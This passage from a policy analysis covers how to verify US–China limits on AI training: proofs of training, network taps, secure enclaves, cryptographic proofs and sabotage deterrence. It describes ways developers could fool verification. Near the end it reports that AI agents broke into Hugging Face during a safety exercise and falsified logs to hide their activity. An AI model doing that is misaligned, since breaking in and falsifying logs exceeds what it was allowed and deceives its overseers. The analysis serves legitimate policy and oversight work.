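| Security features in AI chips | Chips record and sign what they have run | Existing chips are probably not secure enough, and replacing 4 million could cost $120 billion |
| Network taps | Separate devices copy some of the data that passes between chips | The strongest versions need redesigned hardware |
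| Analog sensors | Power meters and similar devices estimate how much work the chips did | The estimates are imprecise, and several technical problems remain unsolved |
| Whistleblower programmes | Employees report violations | Depends on how many people know and how loyal they are |
| Interviews | Inspectors question employees | People may lie convincingly |
| National intelligence | States use spies, intercepted messages and hacking | Other countries cannot easily check the findings |

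The first three layers concern what the chips are computing. Baker and colleagues think a state could probably get around them until researchers make substantial progress. The three layers that rely on people could be available much sooner, although nobody knows how well they would work. These judgements come from a literature review and 18 expert interviews, not from trials, and the paper has not been formally peer reviewed. *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026), by researchers from China, the United States and elsewhere, also describes the available methods as varying in maturity and calls for further research and testing.

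If each of the six layers had an even chance of exposing a violation and they failed independently, a violation would escape all of them less than 2% of the time. Baker and colleagues call the layers "largely independent", but some share a weakness. A state that used only a few loyal and closely watched people would make whistleblowers, interviews and spies all less useful. If those three layers always failed together, they would catch no more violations than one layer alone.

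Network taps and sensors also monitor only the data centres where someone has installed them. To deal with hidden clusters, the technical layers need either a reliable record of every chip's movements or chips that will not run without permission. Such chips might need a new licence every few months, so a hidden cluster would soon be useless. Foster plans to propose a law that would require licences to operate advanced chips. The Chip Security Act does not go that far. CAIS Action Fund, which campaigns for the bill, writes in *The Chip Security Act* that the bill's text includes a statement that it does not require a kill switch.

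Whoever issued the licences could shut down another country's data centres, including those that serve its hospitals and banks. Baker and colleagues suggest that several parties should have to approve any such action. This would reduce the danger of abuse, but a suspect that was one of those parties could block action against itself.

### Why the threshold will not stay put

Suppose better algorithms cut the compute needed for the same result by a factor of three to six each year. The table shows how this would affect a model that takes 10²⁶ operations today, assuming chips get no faster.

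| Years from now | Operations needed | Time on 10,000 chips | Chips needed to finish in six months |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 290 days | 16,000 |
| 1 | 1.7–3.3 × 10²⁵ | 50–100 days | 2,700–5,400 |
| 2 | 0.3–1.1 × 10²⁵ | 8–32 days | 450–1,800 |

After only one year, a developer could train an equally capable model without reaching the threshold, and so without declaring anything. If governments lowered the threshold to keep up, inspectors would have to look for much smaller clusters and would have less time to find them. If inspectors had a 10% chance each month of noticing a secret cluster while it was running, they would have a 63% chance of noticing it over 290 days, but only about a 16% to 29% chance over 50 to 100 days. They might also notice the cluster during construction, but its owner has to build it only once.

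A lower threshold would also apply to more and more people. A training run that only the richest companies could afford when governments wrote the rule might be routine for a university a few years later. Baker and colleagues conclude that verification probably can't prevent anyone from reaching a given capability indefinitely. They propose using it to watch the most advanced models, so that governments could understand new dangers and prepare defences before the same abilities became cheap. On this view, the threshold could stay high or even rise, because its purpose would be to give warning.

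Distributed training creates a similar problem. If ten sites with 1,000 chips each can work as one cluster, a rule that exempts small data centres will miss them. Scher and Thiergart therefore think inspectors may have to monitor even fairly small sites. Splitting up a cluster also gives inspectors more chances to discover part of it. If they had an independent 10% chance of discovering each of the ten sites, they would have a 65% chance of finding at least one. But if the smaller sites were so hard to spot that the chance was only 2% each, the chance of finding at least one would be 18%. Tracking the chips would be more robust, because ten small sites need as many chips as one large site with the same total capacity.

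Training compute is also becoming a less complete measure of what a model can do. Many models give better answers with more computing time per question, and a limit on training does not count that time. A developer could train a model with fewer than 10²⁶ operations and then use thousands of chips to get better answers from it. Limiting the links between chips would not prevent this, because such limits are designed to let the chips keep answering questions. Baker and colleagues would monitor any use of thousands of chips over several months, whether for training or for running models. This would close much of the gap, but inspectors would then be watching the ordinary business of every large AI company.

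Baker and colleagues say that governments needing more time to prepare could slow these trends by limiting how many AI chips companies make or buy, and perhaps by restricting the research on algorithms that uses the most computing power. The limit on production would be easier to check, because inspectors would have fewer than 20 plants to watch. But it would also make computing more expensive for everyone who uses the same chips, including people with no interest in training a large model.

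## Can a developer prove what its computers did without revealing secrets?

Inspectors can know where a developer's chips are without knowing what the chips have been computing. To find out, they could look at the developer's code, data and model, but these are the secrets it most wants to protect. Nuclear inspectors have a similar problem. To confirm that a country is dismantling real warheads and not dummies, they would have to measure the warheads, and the measurements could reveal how to build one.

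One answer is an information barrier, a machine that measures a warhead, hides the data and shows only pass or fail. Neither side can easily trust it, because the host may fear that it secretly stores the data and the inspector may fear that the host has rigged the result. In 2014, Alexander Glaser, Boaz Barak and Robert Goldston proposed a check in which nobody records the secret measurement. They took the idea from zero-knowledge proofs, which convince a checker that a claim is true without revealing anything else.

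### Matching warheads without seeing inside

The check compares each warhead with a reference warhead that the inspectors accept as genuine, perhaps one they picked from a missile in service. A beam of neutrons passes through the object and into a row of detectors, where some of the neutrons leave tiny bubbles in a gel. Normally the pattern of bubbles would show the warhead's internal structure, because some parts block more neutrons than others.

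The host therefore puts bubbles in the detectors beforehand. Suppose the beam would leave 1,200 bubbles in a detector with nothing in the way, but only 500 behind a certain part of a genuine warhead. The host privately preloads that detector with about 700, so that it contains about 1,200 after the test. If the host preloads every detector correctly, they all end up with about 1,200, and the inspector sees the same result as if no warhead had been there. A fake that let through enough neutrons for 600 bubbles would bring that detector's count to about 1,300.

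A count that averages 1,200 typically varies by about 35, the square root of 1,200, so an excess of 100 is nearly three times the usual variation. The variation could also reveal the secret. If the host always preloaded exactly 700 bubbles, only the other 500 would vary, by about 22, and an inspector who tested many warheads could work out the 500 from the spread. The host avoids this by preloading the detectors with a neutron beam, which makes the preload vary randomly too.

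A dishonest host could preload the detectors to match a fake. To prevent this, the inspector randomly decides which set of detectors goes with which object, including the reference. Suppose the host presents nine fakes and one genuine warhead as the reference, with a matching set of detectors for each. The set made for the genuine warhead has only a 10% chance of being paired with it. If any other pairing passes the test 10% of the time, the host's total chance of escaping detection is 19%. Repeating the test with new detectors cuts this to under 4%. A mismatch can also reveal design information about the genuine warhead, which gives the host another reason to be honest.

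Philippe, Goldston and colleagues tested the principle in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification* (2016), using cubes of aluminium and steel hidden under a metal hood. They used seven detectors and repeated each of five tests ten times. When the hidden cubes matched the reference, the detector counts varied only as much as chance would predict. The mismatch was clear when they swapped the pattern from left to right, added a steel cube or removed one. Replacing a steel cube with an aluminium one was harder to detect. A matching object would deviate that much about 1.3% of the time. For such small differences, they recommended a stricter criterion or more tests. The experiment used one angle, one neutron energy and no nuclear material.

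A later experiment, *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances*, used slower neutrons that can also distinguish isotopes. In a real inspection, the host would hide the warhead's signal by adding a filter containing a kilogram or two of plutonium. Inspectors could then learn at most the combined mass of the warhead and filter. But *Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026) warns that measurements of this kind contain so much data that it is hard to prove no secret remains in them.

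Both sides still have to trust something. If the reference warhead is a fake, identical fakes will pass. The host has to be sure the inspector only counts bubbles, because other measurements of the detectors might reveal the preload. Both sides also need seals and guards to stop anyone swapping the objects before the test.

### Re-running parts of a training run

An agreement on AI training would concern how a developer made a model, so inspectors would have to check a process instead of an object. In a proof of training, the developer commits to an account of that process as it happens. Before training starts, it publishes hashes of the data, the code and the model's initial weights. As with the records of drone strikes, a hash lets others check later that nobody has altered a file, without showing them the file now. During training, the developer regularly saves a copy of the model, called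 a checkpoint, and publishes its hash. The checkpoints divide the run into segments.

A checker then picks some segments at random. For each one, the developer hands over the first checkpoint and the data used. The checker confirms that they match the published hashes, re-runs the code and sees whether it produces the next checkpoint. If 5% of the segments are false, the chance that 60 random checks miss all of them is

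0.95⁶⁰ ≈ 5%

This chance barely depends on the length of the training run. If a developer divides a run of 10²⁶ operations into 10,000 equal segments, re-running 60 of them takes 6 × 10²³ operations. A thousand H100 chips could do this in about 17 days at the speed assumed earlier.

Random checks are much worse at finding a small number of false segments. If only 0.5% are false, 60 checks miss them all 74% of the time, and the checker needs about 600 to cut that to 5%. A cheat who had trained a better model elsewhere could swap it in between two checkpoints and need only one false segment. If there were 10,000 segments, 60 random checks would have less than a 1% chance of finding the swap. The checker should therefore also look at the segments in which the model changed most.

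Even an honest developer may not get exactly the same numbers when it repeats a computation, because chips round their results and the rounding depends on the order in which many small calculations finish. A checker can accept small differences, which leaves room for cheating, or ask the developer to fix the order. In June 2026, Peigné-Lefebvre, Nguyen and Wang reported in *Zero knowledge verification for frontier AI training is possible* that fixing the order slowed training by 1.6% to 8.2% for a model with 7 billion weights on eight chips. Fixing the order is harder when developers split each layer of a larger model across several chips. Existing methods can then cut the speed of communication between the chips by 64% to 89%.

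*What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023) proposed combining such records with evidence from the chips. Each chip's built-in software would occasionally save a snapshot of the weights held in the chip's memory. The developer would have to show which training run had produced each snapshot, and governments would monitor the supply of chips so that nobody could secretly collect a large number. If every chip saved a snapshot, checking a random sample of about 300 chips would probably expose a secret run that used 1% of them, just as it would reveal missing chips. Inspectors would have to trust the chip maker's software and be sure that the owner had not altered it.

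*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) addresses ways a developer could lie about a training run. Training usually starts from random weights and takes the data in a random order. A developer who could choose the random numbers afterwards might pass off partly trained weights as a random starting point. To prevent this, the paper proposes that the developer commit in advance to a seed, the number from which the computer generates all the random numbers for the run.

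A developer might also lie about the data it used. Models briefly do unusually well on examples they have just seen, so if a checkpoint does no better on the latest declared examples than on unfamiliar ones, the developer probably did not train on the declared examples. In experiments, these methods caught a wide variety of attacks, including all those then known against an earlier kind of training proof. A state would have much more time and money to look for new attacks. Baker and colleagues still consider detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run an open problem.

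### Watching the cables

The developer produces all the hashes in a proof of training, so it could invent a small training run and publish hashes for that while its computers did something else. Network taps could help with this problem. The developer also has to hand over real data and weights to whoever re-runs the segments. Doing the re-runs in a secure place could help keep them secret.

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes capturing, hashing and timestamping all traffic entering or leaving a data centre. If challenged, the developer would have to show that its declared work accounts for this traffic. A secret training run would normally need data to come in and a finished model to go out, and neither would match a declared job.

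*A System Overview for Near-Term, Low-Trust AI Compute Verification* (2026), a working paper, describes a similar system that engineers could fit quickly to existing data centres. *There is no need for mutually trusted chips* presents the same system and explains that inspectors would receive only signed hashes. They could then require the developer to enter a random sample of the original records into a secure evaluation environment, which would release only an answer in an agreed format.

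Several machines would repeat each calculation and compare results, so neither side would have to trust a processor supplied by the other. If the United States and China each supplied some of the machines, for instance, a rigged American one would produce different results from the Chinese ones. Both sides would have to trust only simple analog components that both can inspect.

Both sides would still depend on the security of the building. Someone could send a secret model out through a single untapped cable, and a hidden transmitter in the evaluation environment could leak the developer's records. The timestamps also depend on the tap's clock, so an owner who could stop it could use the computers for hours without having to account for that time.

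### Attestation and built-in rules

Some chips can produce evidence of what code they are running. A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a protected area of a computer whose contents even the machine's owner should be unable to read. It can sign a hash of the code it is running, a process called attestation. An inspector could check the signature to confirm that a developer was running an approved program, such as one that counted training operations and stopped at the agreed limit.

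Enclaves are fast, and companies already use them to protect customers' data. *Enforcing Accountable Disclosure in Confidential AI* (2026) mentions a Microsoft service and similar work at OpenAI and Anthropic. It also warns that a program's output may reveal information from inside the enclave, so inspectors and developers would have to agree on what the program is allowed to report.

An inspector who accepts an attestation has to trust the company that made the chip. If the company kept a copy of the chip's secret key, or left a way around the enclave's protections, someone could sign false statements that looked genuine. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues consider this a serious weakness for an international agreement, because only a few companies make the chips. The inspector also needs to know that the statement is recent, and can send the chip a new random number to include in its signature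 so that the owner cannot reuse an old statement. To verify what the chip did last month, the inspector would also need a complete log and a clock that the owner could not change.

Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEGs, would go further by enforcing rules. A secure processor beside the AI chip would check the chip's work and stop anything the agreement forbids. It would halt a prohibited training run at the threshold, so governments would not have to discover the run and respond before the developer finished and copied the model. The parties could also update the rule, for example by lowering the threshold as algorithms improved.

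The parties would have to trust the device's design, the factory and whoever could change the rules. Publishing the design would let experts from both countries look for hidden weaknesses. They would also need to confirm that the finished chips matched the design, which Baker and colleagues list as an unsolved research problem. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues estimate that special verification chips would take six to ten years to reach regulators. They expect an open design to take longer because countries would have to agree on it.

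### Cryptographic proofs

A cryptographic proof can confirm a calculation without anyone having to trust the chip that did it. The developer rewrites the calculation as a large set of equations and commits to the values in them. It then answers random questions that it would almost certainly get wrong if those values did not satisfy the equations.

A common method called sumcheck can check a sum of a billion terms in about 30 rounds, because each round halves the number of terms left. In every round, the developer describes a simple curve and the checker tests it at a random point. Two different straight lines cross at most once, and other simple curves cross only a few times, so a developer who gave the wrong curve would very likely be caught if the checker chose from an enormous number of points.

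Checking a finished proof takes at most a few seconds, but producing one takes much longer. Xia, Xu and Wang (2026) collected the figures below in *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI*. The figures are not directly comparable because they come from systems that used different hardware and settings.

| What the proof covers | Size of model | Time to produce the proof |
|---|---|---|
| One pass through a text of 2,048 tokens | 13 billion weights | About 13 minutes |
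| One step of fine-tuning, in which only a small add-on to the model changes | 3 to 13 billion weights | 2 to 4 minutes, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself |
| Parts of a test on 512 tokens chosen by an auditor | 13 billion weights | About 2 minutes |
| Generating an answer | 31 billion weights | About 0.02 seconds a token, according to a company blog |

The proofs are slow partly because they need exact arithmetic, often with numbers 256 bits long, while AI chips gain speed by using short numbers, often 8 or 16 bits long, and rounding the results. The proofs also have to account for every intermediate result. Even one fine-tuning step of a model with 7 billion weights takes about 2.9 terabytes of memory in total, so the computer has to work through the layers one at a time.

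If proving a step takes 1,000 times as long as the step itself, proving all of a 29-day training run would take about 80 years on the same chips. Proving only 60 of 10,000 segments would still take six times as long as the original run. The developer could instead prove 60 single steps out of a million, which would take 6% as long as the run. If 5% of the steps were false, checking 60 would have a 95% chance of finding at least one.

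Shorter segments require more storage, because the developer needs the model's weights from the start of each one. For a model with 405 billion weights, each copy takes up about 810 gigabytes, so a million copies would need 810,000 terabytes. Peigné-Lefebvre and colleagues would keep the last 100 copies, or 81 terabytes, and rebuild older ones from occasional checkpoints.

Their design combines published hashes, network taps and cryptographic proofs. When an auditor challenges a step, the developer re-runs it on its own chips. A proof then shows that a random sample of the numbers in that step is correct and matches the published hashes. They expect the system, excluding the proofs, to add 2% to 10% to the cost of training, and think a first version could be ready in about three years. They cite Baker and colleagues' estimate that proving an entire training run with earlier methods would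 cost about 500,000 times as much as the training itself.

Nobody has yet measured the 2% to 10% in a full training run. The design does not cover runs spread over several data centres. It also leaves out reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for its answers, and mixture-of-experts models, which use only some of their weights for each token. The researchers acknowledge that both are increasingly important for the most advanced AI.

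Cryptographic proofs can also check a finished model. In *zkLLMPoT* (2026), the developer commits to a set of weights and proves that they achieve a certain score on a test, without revealing the weights. The computation needed for the proof does not depend on how long the training took. This could support a rule that developers must test advanced models before releasing them, but a test score does not show how much computing went into the model.

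Cryptographic proofs do not require trust in a chip maker, but inspectors still have to be sure that the equations describe the calculation the agreement covers. They also have to be sure that the proof is about the model the developer actually uses, because a developer could give a flawless proof about one model and release another.

### How much does an answer give away?

A rival learns something even if it is told only whether a developer has complied. Information theory measures the amount learned in bits. One bit is the amount learned from the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A rival that was already 95% sure a training run was under the limit would learn about 0.3 bits on average from finding out whether it was. Learning the number of operations to within 1%, when it could be anything from 10²⁴ to 10²⁶, could provide almost 9 bits.

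Inspectors can also learn more by asking repeated questions. If they could choose a new threshold each time, ten yes-or-no answers would place the run in one of 1,024 size ranges. An agreement can prevent this by fixing the questions in advance. The number of bits also doesn't measure how much the information matters. Whether a rival has finished training its largest model is one bit, but a government might value it more than gigabytes of routine records.

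Some designers now list exactly what their systems reveal. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for proving that commercial AI services give genuine answers, still reveals the length and timing of each answer and when the company updates its model. It also reveals how much hidden reasoning the model does before answering, though AI services already disclose this. The design omits a running count of all requests because it would show how busy the service was.

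Daley reports that recent work on minimal disclosure has produced a way to measure and reduce information leakage in six narrowly defined verification tasks. He adds that this doesn't show a whole monitoring system could keep its secrets from a hostile state. He wants designers to specify what each tool reveals beyond compliance, and to test what a rival could learn by asking repeated questions or combining the answers with other data. The inspected country should also receive evidence of what happened to its information. These measures would not restrict what a rival collects with its own spies and satellites.

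### What about undeclared computers?

A proof about declared computers provides no evidence about undeclared ones, just as testing one warhead provides no evidence about others in a bunker the inspectors don't know about. Baker and colleagues therefore treat checking declared uses of computing and ruling out undeclared ones as separate goals.

Even perfect proofs about declared chips would do little to reassure an observer who thought most cheaters would use undeclared ones. Inspections limited to certain buildings have the same weakness. Inspectors would still have to search for undeclared chips, and *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) notes that nobody has established how small a cluster they could find or sufficiently studied active concealment.

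Better proofs also give a cheat more reason to use undeclared chips. If every cheat did so, a clean result on the declared chips would not lower the observer's suspicion. The proofs would still make cheating harder, because a country would have to buy and hide a separate cluster instead of misusing its declared data centres.

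## What can rivals do when verification stays incomplete?

No American inspector has visited a Russian nuclear base under New START since 2020. The 2010 treaty limited each side to 1,550 deployed warheads on 700 missiles and bombers. According to the Los Angeles Times' *A half-century of U.S.-Russian arms control ends* (2026), inspections stopped because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in February 2023 but promised to respect the limits. Fox News' *No limits, no inspections* (2026) adds that Russia stopped exchanging data, though both governments said they were still observing the limits. Neither could properly check the other's compliance during the three years before the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

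Rivals who cannot fully verify each other's compliance can still restrain themselves, settle for a less demanding agreement, threaten to sabotage each other's projects, or leave restraint to companies.

### Limits without inspections

Satellite images can show how many missile silos, submarines and bombers a state has, but not how many warheads a missile carries. Under New START, inspectors could visit operating bases up to ten times a year and pick a missile to have its warheads counted. If a state had put too many warheads on one missile in ten, ten random picks in a year would have a 65% chance of including at least one of those missiles. Once the visits stopped, the United States had to estimate Russia's warhead count from intelligence. In January 2025, the State Department told Congress that Russia had probably been close to the warhead limit for much of 2024 and might have exceeded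 it slightly at times.

A hundred extra warheads would put a state about 6% over the limit and would hardly change what it could do in a war. By Nitze's standard of military significance, the United States could therefore accept that much doubt. Restraint without inspections works best when only large violations matter and large violations are hard to hide, as with battleships in the 1930s.

Even published estimates need careful reading. Experts cited by Fox News think each side has about 1,700 deployed warheads and roughly 4,000 in total, which leaves some 2,300 in reserve. The deployed figure does not show a breach of New START, because the treaty counted each bomber as one warhead however many it could carry. TASS's *FACTBOX* (2026) points out that the treaty never counted the reserve warheads, although either side could deploy them relatively quickly. New START's inspectors could not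 have prevented such a deployment, but they might have noticed it sooner.

In 2025, President Vladimir Putin offered to keep New START's limits for another year if Washington did the same. President Trump did not commit. Two days after the treaty expired, Lewis and Stein (2026) mentioned in the podcast episode *(Just Like) New START is Over* a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides discussed a future agreement. After the six months, Kommersant reported no dialogue. Washington wanted a better agreement that included China, and Moscow saw no point in making further proposals.

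The main American objection to extending New START was the weapons it left out, rather than verification. Trump did call the treaty a "bad deal" that was being "grossly violated". But DiNanno, the undersecretary of state, argued that an extension would not have benefited the United States even if it had been legally possible, because the treaty did not cover Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons or China's growing arsenal. The treaty also stayed in force for almost six years after inspections stopped, so its lapse is poor evidence that agreements collapse once nobody can check them.

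The end of inspections is better evidence for Coe and Vaynman's transparency–security trade-off. In 2022, Russia complained that flight bans and problems with visas and payments kept its inspectors out of the United States, so inspections would have favoured the Americans. In 2023, Putin said that Russia could not show Americans its nuclear sites while the United States and its allies were seeking Russia's defeat in Ukraine.

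The Quincy Institute's *Prospects and Problems for Reinvigorating Superpower Nuclear Cooperation* recommends accepting Putin's offer and adding some verification. It acknowledges the sceptics' view that Russia and China have a poor record of keeping agreements, so a promise would constrain only the United States. Others point out that the United States left the treaty on intermediate-range missiles and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran, so Moscow and Beijing have a similar complaint.

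An informal limit is also easy to abandon when circumstances change. The Quincy Institute reports proposals in the United States to triple the number of deployed weapons, partly in response to China. Kang's *Trump, Xi, Putin Wrap Up Historic Summit* puts China's arsenal at more than 600 warheads, compared with over 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, a count that seems to include retired weapons. Beijing wants the other two to make large cuts before it accepts any limit. At the three countries' summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, President Xi Jinping proposed regular high-level exchanges and a way to communicate in a crisis. According to The Korea Times, Putin said the leaders' joint declaration set no ambitious goals and would not force anyone to comply.

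### Asking for warning instead of a cap

Governments could also agree on something less tempting to violate. Daley considers a deal in which the United States and China would declare in advance every AI training run above a certain size and let the other side monitor it. Both could keep developing more powerful models, and would give up only the ability to do so by surprise.

Suppose a rival's unexpected breakthrough would force a government into a crash programme costing 100. If the chance of such a surprise is 10% a year without warning and 2% with it, warning saves the government 8 a year on average. The government should accept a deal that provides this warning if keeping its own large training runs secret is worth less than 8 a year.

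A developer also has less reason to cheat on a warning agreement than on a cap, because it gains only secrecy rather than a model it could not otherwise have. If that secrecy is worth a tenth of what the developer would lose if caught, a detection probability of about 9% is enough to deter cheating.

However, each side gains most from hiding the training runs that would most alarm the other. The other side also needs warning before the developer finishes and copies the model. Daley therefore wants monitoring during training, a fast way to challenge suspicious activity, and penalties agreed in advance, such as stricter inspections or the loss of access to the other side's market. Declarations of training runs would still not reveal abilities that a finished model gains from more computing time per question.

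Carnegie Endowment (2026) suggests an even smaller bargain in which the two countries share information about new threats and how to test for them. They might compare tests for whether a model can discover new pathogens or escape its developer's control. Each could run the tests at home, so neither would have to believe what the other said about its own models. But neither would learn what the other was building.

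### The US–China dialogue

During trade talks in the United States in September 2026, American and Chinese officials held their first dialogue on AI, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026), a report in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times. The idea came from a summit in Beijing in May. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* says Beijing announced the dialogue as a formal result of that summit, while Washington at first issued no matching statement.

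When Xi visited Washington later in September, the two governments agreed to continue the talks and set up a channel for communicating about AI incidents. The White House called this the "Super Intelligence Dialogue", using Trump's preferred term for AI. Berkowitz (2026) noted in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* that nobody had made clear which incidents would qualify or what each side would have to tell the other. According to Yeni Şafak's *China calls US AI dialogue 'important pathway' for global governance*, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent mentioned uncontrollable AI agents and the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state groups as possible topics.

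Experts interviewed by VOA, the US government's international broadcaster, were more specific about what the incident channel might handle. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, thought one likely trigger would be an AI agent breaking into websites in either country. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expected the two sides to concentrate on serious harm, such as an accidental cyberattack that shut down a hospital.

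This kind of channel can reduce suspicion even though neither side can check what the other says. Suppose AI agents from one country disrupt hospitals in another, and the second country's government thinks an accident and an attack are equally likely. Suppose governments promptly report 90% of accidents, and attackers would pass off 30% of attacks as accidents. If the first country promptly reports an accident, the chance that it was one rises from 50% to 75%.

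But if no report comes, that chance falls to about 13%. Silence then looks incriminating, even if a company simply hasn't told its own government what happened. Triolo says both countries would first need rules requiring large AI companies to report serious incidents, and then an agreed threshold for notifying the other side. The companies may not know the facts either. VOA recalls that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI's models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide their activity by falsifying logs.

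*Establishing a U.S.-China AI Risk and Incident Dialogue*, from the American think tank IAPS, proposes a permanent body with groups of technical officials, companies and cybersecurity experts. After an incident, the two sides would consult each other and review what had happened. The proposal borrows from a long-standing arrangement in which the American and Chinese armed forces discuss safety at sea.

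Mint's *Trump's Treasury Secretary* reports that, before the November summit in Shenzhen, Bessent said the AI dialogue was meant to prevent misunderstandings, share methods for testing advanced models and keep human judgement in control. The summit produced no major breakthrough. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China’s best option to contain chip row* reports that the Chinese account of the meeting included a promise of more cooperation on AI, days after Washington tightened its chip controls. The Taiwanese newspaper United Daily News reported that both governments had confirmed the next round of the dialogue for 27 November. It is unclear whether that round took place or what resulted from it.

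Bessent announced one result from Shenzhen. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes him as saying that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved". But VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this understanding. The two governments have therefore not publicly defined a "major" operation or how much a human must do. Even if they agreed on a text, an outsider could not easily tell whether a person had made the decision, as the talks on autonomous weapons show.

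Chris McGuire, a former US National Security Council official, thinks the modest results of the September summit may be close to the most that current relations allow. He still sees value in the talks, because they could help both governments understand the risks.

### Preparing for an agreement nobody has reached

Researchers can work on verification before their governments know whether they want it. In a joint US–Chinese paper published on 24 November 2026, Shih and colleagues draw on past cooperation to explore how far the two countries could work together on verification. They then examine how broad goals for AI could become concrete claims that somebody can check. For example, an inspector could test a claim that a company had trained no model above a certain size, but a promise to develop AI responsibly is too vague to test.

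They also discuss oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification, which they regard as complementary. These seem to mean, roughly, inspections and interviews, technical evidence about a computation, and monitoring of chips and data centres. The methods might make up for some of each other's weaknesses. For example, inspectors could learn about a hidden data centre from its staff, while a proof could confirm what a declared data centre had done without exposing its code.

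The paper also considers how the two countries could develop such tools in a way both would trust, which is more useful than another American design that China would have to take on faith. But it was written by researchers and commits neither government to anything. It says that finding arrangements both countries can accept will require discussion with officials and companies.

Daley also wants joint testing of verification tools before negotiators settle into fixed positions, as the Group of Scientific Experts did for detecting nuclear explosions. That group took two decades, so Daley thinks work on AI would have to move in short cycles, perhaps starting with unofficial exercises in which laboratories, chip makers and government agencies test what each tool can detect and how quickly.

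### When better monitoring leads to demands for more

Better verification tools may not bring the two sides closer to an agreement. As Daley argues, a government that fears spying shares less, and the remaining doubt leads the other side to ask for more. Domestic opponents of the agreement then use that doubt to argue for a higher standard of proof, which requires more access and makes the first government even more afraid of spying.

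AI can speed up the loop because better software extracts more information from the same data. The earlier example of the transparency–security trade-off assumed a 10% chance of secret arming. A deal was possible when each 10 percentage points of detection shifted 0.2 of the value of a war to the observer, but not when they shifted 0.6. Software that let the observer learn three times as many secrets from the same inspections would end the deal, even if neither government's intentions had changed.

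Some demands for more access will be sincere, and others will be meant to kill the agreement. Daley says the advantage goes to anyone who can present every imaginable way of cheating as proof that the agreement can't be verified. He suggests that independent teams test such claims under assumptions both sides accept in advance, then publish how likely each method is to work. A panel with security clearance could handle results that would teach others how to cheat if published, but only if both governments trust the panel. Daley expects his measures to slow the loop but not stop it.

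Reciprocal inspections also give a government a reason to moderate its demands for access, since it must grant its rival the same access. In the talks on intermediate-range missiles, American officials settled for less access once they began to worry about Soviet inspectors in American factories. In the United States and China, however, the politicians demanding more access may not be the people responsible for protecting their country's secrets, so this restraint may come late or not at all.

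### Threatening to sabotage a rival's project

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang propose a form of restraint that does not depend on trust or a treaty. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang is now Meta's chief AI officer. They call this restraint mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, after the Cold War doctrine of mutual assured destruction, under which neither superpower could start a nuclear war without being destroyed in return.

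Under MAIM, a state that tried to gain dominance through AI could expect its rivals to sabotage the project. They would start by spying on it. They might then secretly tamper with the training data or the model, launch cyberattacks on the data centre's power or cooling and, as a last resort, bomb the building. Hendrycks and his co-authors think sabotage is easy enough that the great powers are already in this situation. If each side knows that the other can wreck its project, neither gains much by racing ahead.

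Whether the threat deters depends on how much a successful project would be worth. Suppose a project has a 50% chance of success if nobody interferes, and its sponsor loses only its investment if somebody does.

| Value of success, compared with the project's cost | Share of projects rivals must stop to make it unprofitable |
|---|---|
| Four times | 50% |
| Ten times | 80% |
| A hundred times | 98% |

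If rivals detect 90% of projects in time and can stop 90% of those they detect, they will stop 81% of all projects. That is just enough to deter a project worth ten times its cost, but far from enough to deter one worth a hundred times its cost. If they detect only 80%, they will stop 72%, and even the project worth ten times its cost becomes worth attempting. Sabotage therefore depends on timely detection as much as a treaty does, and saboteurs have to manage it without inspectors.

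Critics doubt that rivals could see enough of each other's AI research to judge when to act. *Seeking Stability in the Competition for AI Advantage* (2025), by RAND analysts including Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, questions the comparison with nuclear deterrence. A government knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack and can then retaliate. Under MAIM, a government has to act first, based on its own judgement of where a rival's research is heading. This resembles preventive war more than retaliation, and a target that considered the attack unjustified might hit back.

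Jason Ross Arnold, a political scientist, makes a related argument in *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025). Rivals who closely track chips and data centres with spies and satellites may still miss an algorithmic improvement that lets a smaller project succeed, or mistake ordinary research for a bid for dominance. As in Debs and Monteiro's theory of preventive war, the more effective sabotage is, the less suspicion rivals need before it is worth using, so more of it will hit projects that threatened nobody.

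In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (2025), Hendrycks and Adam Khoja answer their critics by arguing that deterrence does not require perfect information and that large AI companies are poor at keeping secrets from foreign intelligence services. They would also focus on AI systems that take over AI research and rapidly improve their successors, a danger that is easier to recognise than superintelligence. They consider the alternatives worse, since a government that openly raced for dominance would invite the same sabotage.

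The point about imperfect information is right if the prize is modest or the punishment goes well beyond the lost investment. A state that expected an attack on all its data centres would have much more to lose than the table shows. But a threat of that size is less believable, because carrying it out could start a war. The proposed red line is also less clear than it sounds, because AI can take over research gradually, and there may be no month in which a company obviously crosses the line.

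The attacks on Iraq and Iran suggest that striking a rival's programme can also make it harder to monitor. After Israel bombed the Osirak reactor, Iraq hid its nuclear programme better, and after the strikes of 2025 inspectors lost track of Iran's uranium. A government that expects sabotage has good reason to scatter its computers, put them underground and say nothing about them. Its rivals would then have less information, and so more reason to strike early.

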